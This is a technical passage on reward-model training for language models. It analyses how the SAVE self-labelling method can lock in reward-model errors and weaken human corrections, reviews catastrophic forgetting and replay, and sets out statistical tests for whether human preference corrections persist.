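A newer method, SAVE, goes further and turns the policy's answers into labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, add a small network called a value head to the reward model. For each prompt, it predicts V, the average score of the policy's answers. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
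2. Answers that score above V count as good and those below V as bad. If a prompt has only one kind, the method skips it.
3. The reward model trains to raise the good answers above V and push the bad ones below it.
4. The value head trains to match the average score of the 16 answers.
5. The policy trains on the updated reward model's scores.

With one good answer and one bad one, the loss in the third step is

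−log σ(R_good − V) − log σ(V − R_bad)

where R is an answer's score. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with V as the opponent in both comparisons. A filter drops answers close to V, but it is lenient. In the main experiments, an answer has to be at least 1.10 points from V at the start of training, and from the halfway point every answer passes.

V, which Wang and colleagues call an anchor, only tracks the reward model's own scores. Suppose the reward model scores unsourced medical advice 4 and the same advice with a source 1, although people prefer the sourced version. If the policy writes both equally often, V is about 2.5, and SAVE raises the score for unsourced advice and lowers the score for sourced advice. If the policy writes only unsourced advice, all its answers score about the same, so SAVE has nothing to contrast them with. Mistakes like this one can therefore become locked in, as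 they can with other hard self-labels.

SAVE can also weaken a correct human judgement. When there are several good answers, the full loss pulls very unequal scores closer together. If two answers score 1 and 4 points above V, an update raises the lower score and reduces the higher one. This helps prevent runaway scores, but it would also shrink a difference the model had learned from human corrections.

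SAVE therefore draws on human judgement only through the reward model's initial training. In the experiments, that model was a 3-billion-parameter version of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose training labels already came mostly from AI judges and other reward models. The next table gives its average accuracy on six benchmarks, using answers from two policies.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
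|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference pairs | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| SAVE with the actual group average in place of V | 69.0% | 68.6% |

SAVE raised the average score only 0.3 to 0.9 points more than further training on existing pairs did. The starting model scored 68.4% on the benchmark that measures agreement with human preferences. SAVE was run with two policies and three reinforcement-learning algorithms, and it lowered that score in four of the six runs, to as little as 67.5%. The highest score in any run was 68.7%.

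The bottom row is puzzling because the value head is trained to predict the same average that caused the collapse. SAVE may work partly because that prediction is imperfect. In one of the paper's examples, two equally correct answers scored 7.5 and 7.7, while the value head's prediction, V, was only 5.4. Both answers therefore counted as good, whereas an exact average would have counted one of them as bad. If so, a more accurate value head could make SAVE worse.

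The policies improved, according to an AI judge. The Qwen3 policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with ordinary training, 53.3% with SAVE, and 54.2% when a new policy was trained with the finished reward model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human studies would be stronger evidence. A developer could tie the method more closely to human judgments by including human-labelled pairs in every update and stopping when the loss on held-out human labels rises, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

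### Do new corrections undo old ones?

Neural networks can lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) calls this catastrophic forgetting and treats it as a conflict between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. A new correction can weaken the effect of an old one if their gradients are opposed.

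Retraining on all the labels in every round avoids the problem, since the old corrections are still in the training set. Their influence can still shrink as the set grows. If people have changed their minds, the developer also has to remove the outdated labels, or they will counteract the new ones.

The risk is greater when an existing reward model trains only on new corrections. *FLoRA* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model for closing a drawer on a small set of preferences about the robot's style. Afterwards, the model gave high scores only in a narrow range of situations, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. The paper calls this catastrophic reward forgetting.

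The usual defence against forgetting is replay, which mixes some old data into the new training. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) measured its effect on a network that predicted rewards while an agent learned a series of tasks. The researchers tested how well the network separated successful steps from unrewarded ones, first just after it learned a task and again at the end of training. On a task that the policy always forgot, the ratio of the final score to the first was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 in three runs. The network still separated the steps about as well as before, though the researchers had expected some forgetting. Without replay, new tasks completely overwrote the network's internal representation. These rewards came from completing tasks, not from human preferences, which are noisier and can contradict each other.

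A small amount of replay can be enough for language models. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), further training added 13.1 points to the loss in performance of a model that had repeatedly practised the same solutions to reasoning problems. Replaying earlier texts as 6.25% of each batch cut this to 1.1 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers didn't test replay under their harsher training conditions. In a reward model's batch of 32 pairs, the same share would be two old corrections. A developer with 100 old corrections and 3,200 training pairs would replay each correction twice.

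Replay doesn't always need stored data. In a toy experiment with four simple tasks, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) eliminated forgetting by replaying text the model had generated itself. Replaying a reward model's own labels helps preserve a correction if the model made them after the correction, but earlier labels help restore the mistake. Storing the human corrections is safer, and a few hundred of them take up almost no space.

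A penalty on how far a model moves also has to be measured on the cases it is meant to protect. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a KL penalty measured on new tasks didn't stop policies from forgetting old ones, and argues that the penalty should use data from the old tasks. A developer who wants to protect old corrections should likewise check the margins on the corrected pairs.

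*HPSv3++* (2026) does something similar for a reward model that judges generated images. To extend the model to newer image generators, its developers compare the gradient from each batch of new preferences with the gradient from a batch of old ones. When the two conflict, the standard form of this technique removes the conflicting part:

g = g_new − (g_new·g_old / |g_old|²) g_old

If the step is small, the resulting update leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged. This protects only what that batch covers, so rare corrections need to appear in it often.

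### Testing whether a correction took hold

A developer can find out whether a correction lasted by scoring the reward model on four held-out human sets:

- **The corrected kind of case.** New pairs that contain the same mistake, such as medical advice without a source.
- **Close variants.** The same mistake in other settings, such as unsourced legal advice, along with pairs in which a superficial cue like length points the other way.
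- **Unrelated cases.** Pairs on other topics, including some from earlier corrections.
- **Answers from the newest policy.** Fresh pairs on the corrected topic, some of which include the answers that the reward model scores highest.

The first three sets can stay the same from round to round, but the last needs new human labels whenever the policy changes. None of the prompts should appear in the training data. The reward model should be compared with one trained in the same way but without the corrections, since accuracy on the newest answers may fall simply because they are harder to judge.

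| Corrected kind | Close variants | Unrelated | Newest policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Same | Better | The correction took hold |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | Dilution, lock-in or memorised training pairs |
| Better | Worse | Same | Varies | The model learned the wrong feature |
| Better | Better | Worse | Varies | Forgetting or overcorrection |
| Better | Better | Same | Same | The policy now makes mistakes that the correction doesn't reach |

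Suppose each set has 400 pairs and the reward model matches people's choices on 70% of them. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points. Testing the models with and without corrections on different samples would give a margin of 6.4 points for the difference between them.

Scoring the same pairs with both models is more precise. If the corrections fix b pairs and break c others out of n, then

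change = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Fixing 48 of 400 pairs and breaking 24 raises accuracy by 6 points, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. That is enough to show an improvement, but its size could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. Small losses on unrelated cases are harder to detect. If the corrections change the verdict on 5% of unrelated pairs, reducing the margin of error to one point takes about 1,900 of those pairs.

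Disagreement between people also makes a correction's effect look smaller than it is. If labellers split 84 to 16 on every pair, a reward model whose agreement with the majority view rises by 10 points gains only 6.8 points when measured against single votes. Taking the majority of three votes raises the measured gain to 8.6 points, but for a fixed number of votes, labelling more pairs once each is still more efficient.

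To find out how many corrections they need, the developer can train separate reward models with 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 corrections instead of relying on a single before-and-after comparison. All the models should use the same machine labels and the same number of training steps, and each smaller set of corrections should be a random part of the next larger one. If adding corrections improves accuracy on the corrected kind of case but not on close variants, collecting more of the same corrections is unlikely to help. If accuracy on all four test sets stays flat up to 400 corrections, the developer should check for dilution before buying more.

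Training the same model twice can give different results, so each number of corrections needs several runs. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this variation widens the 4.1-point margin to about 4.8 when comparing averages of three runs. Three runs for each of five sets of corrections requires training 15 reward models.

The developer should then run at least one more round of policy training and reward-model retraining, and repeat the test. Suppose accuracy on the kind of case that was corrected has fallen by 2 percentage points and 10% of the verdicts have changed. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is 3.1 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 960 pairs.
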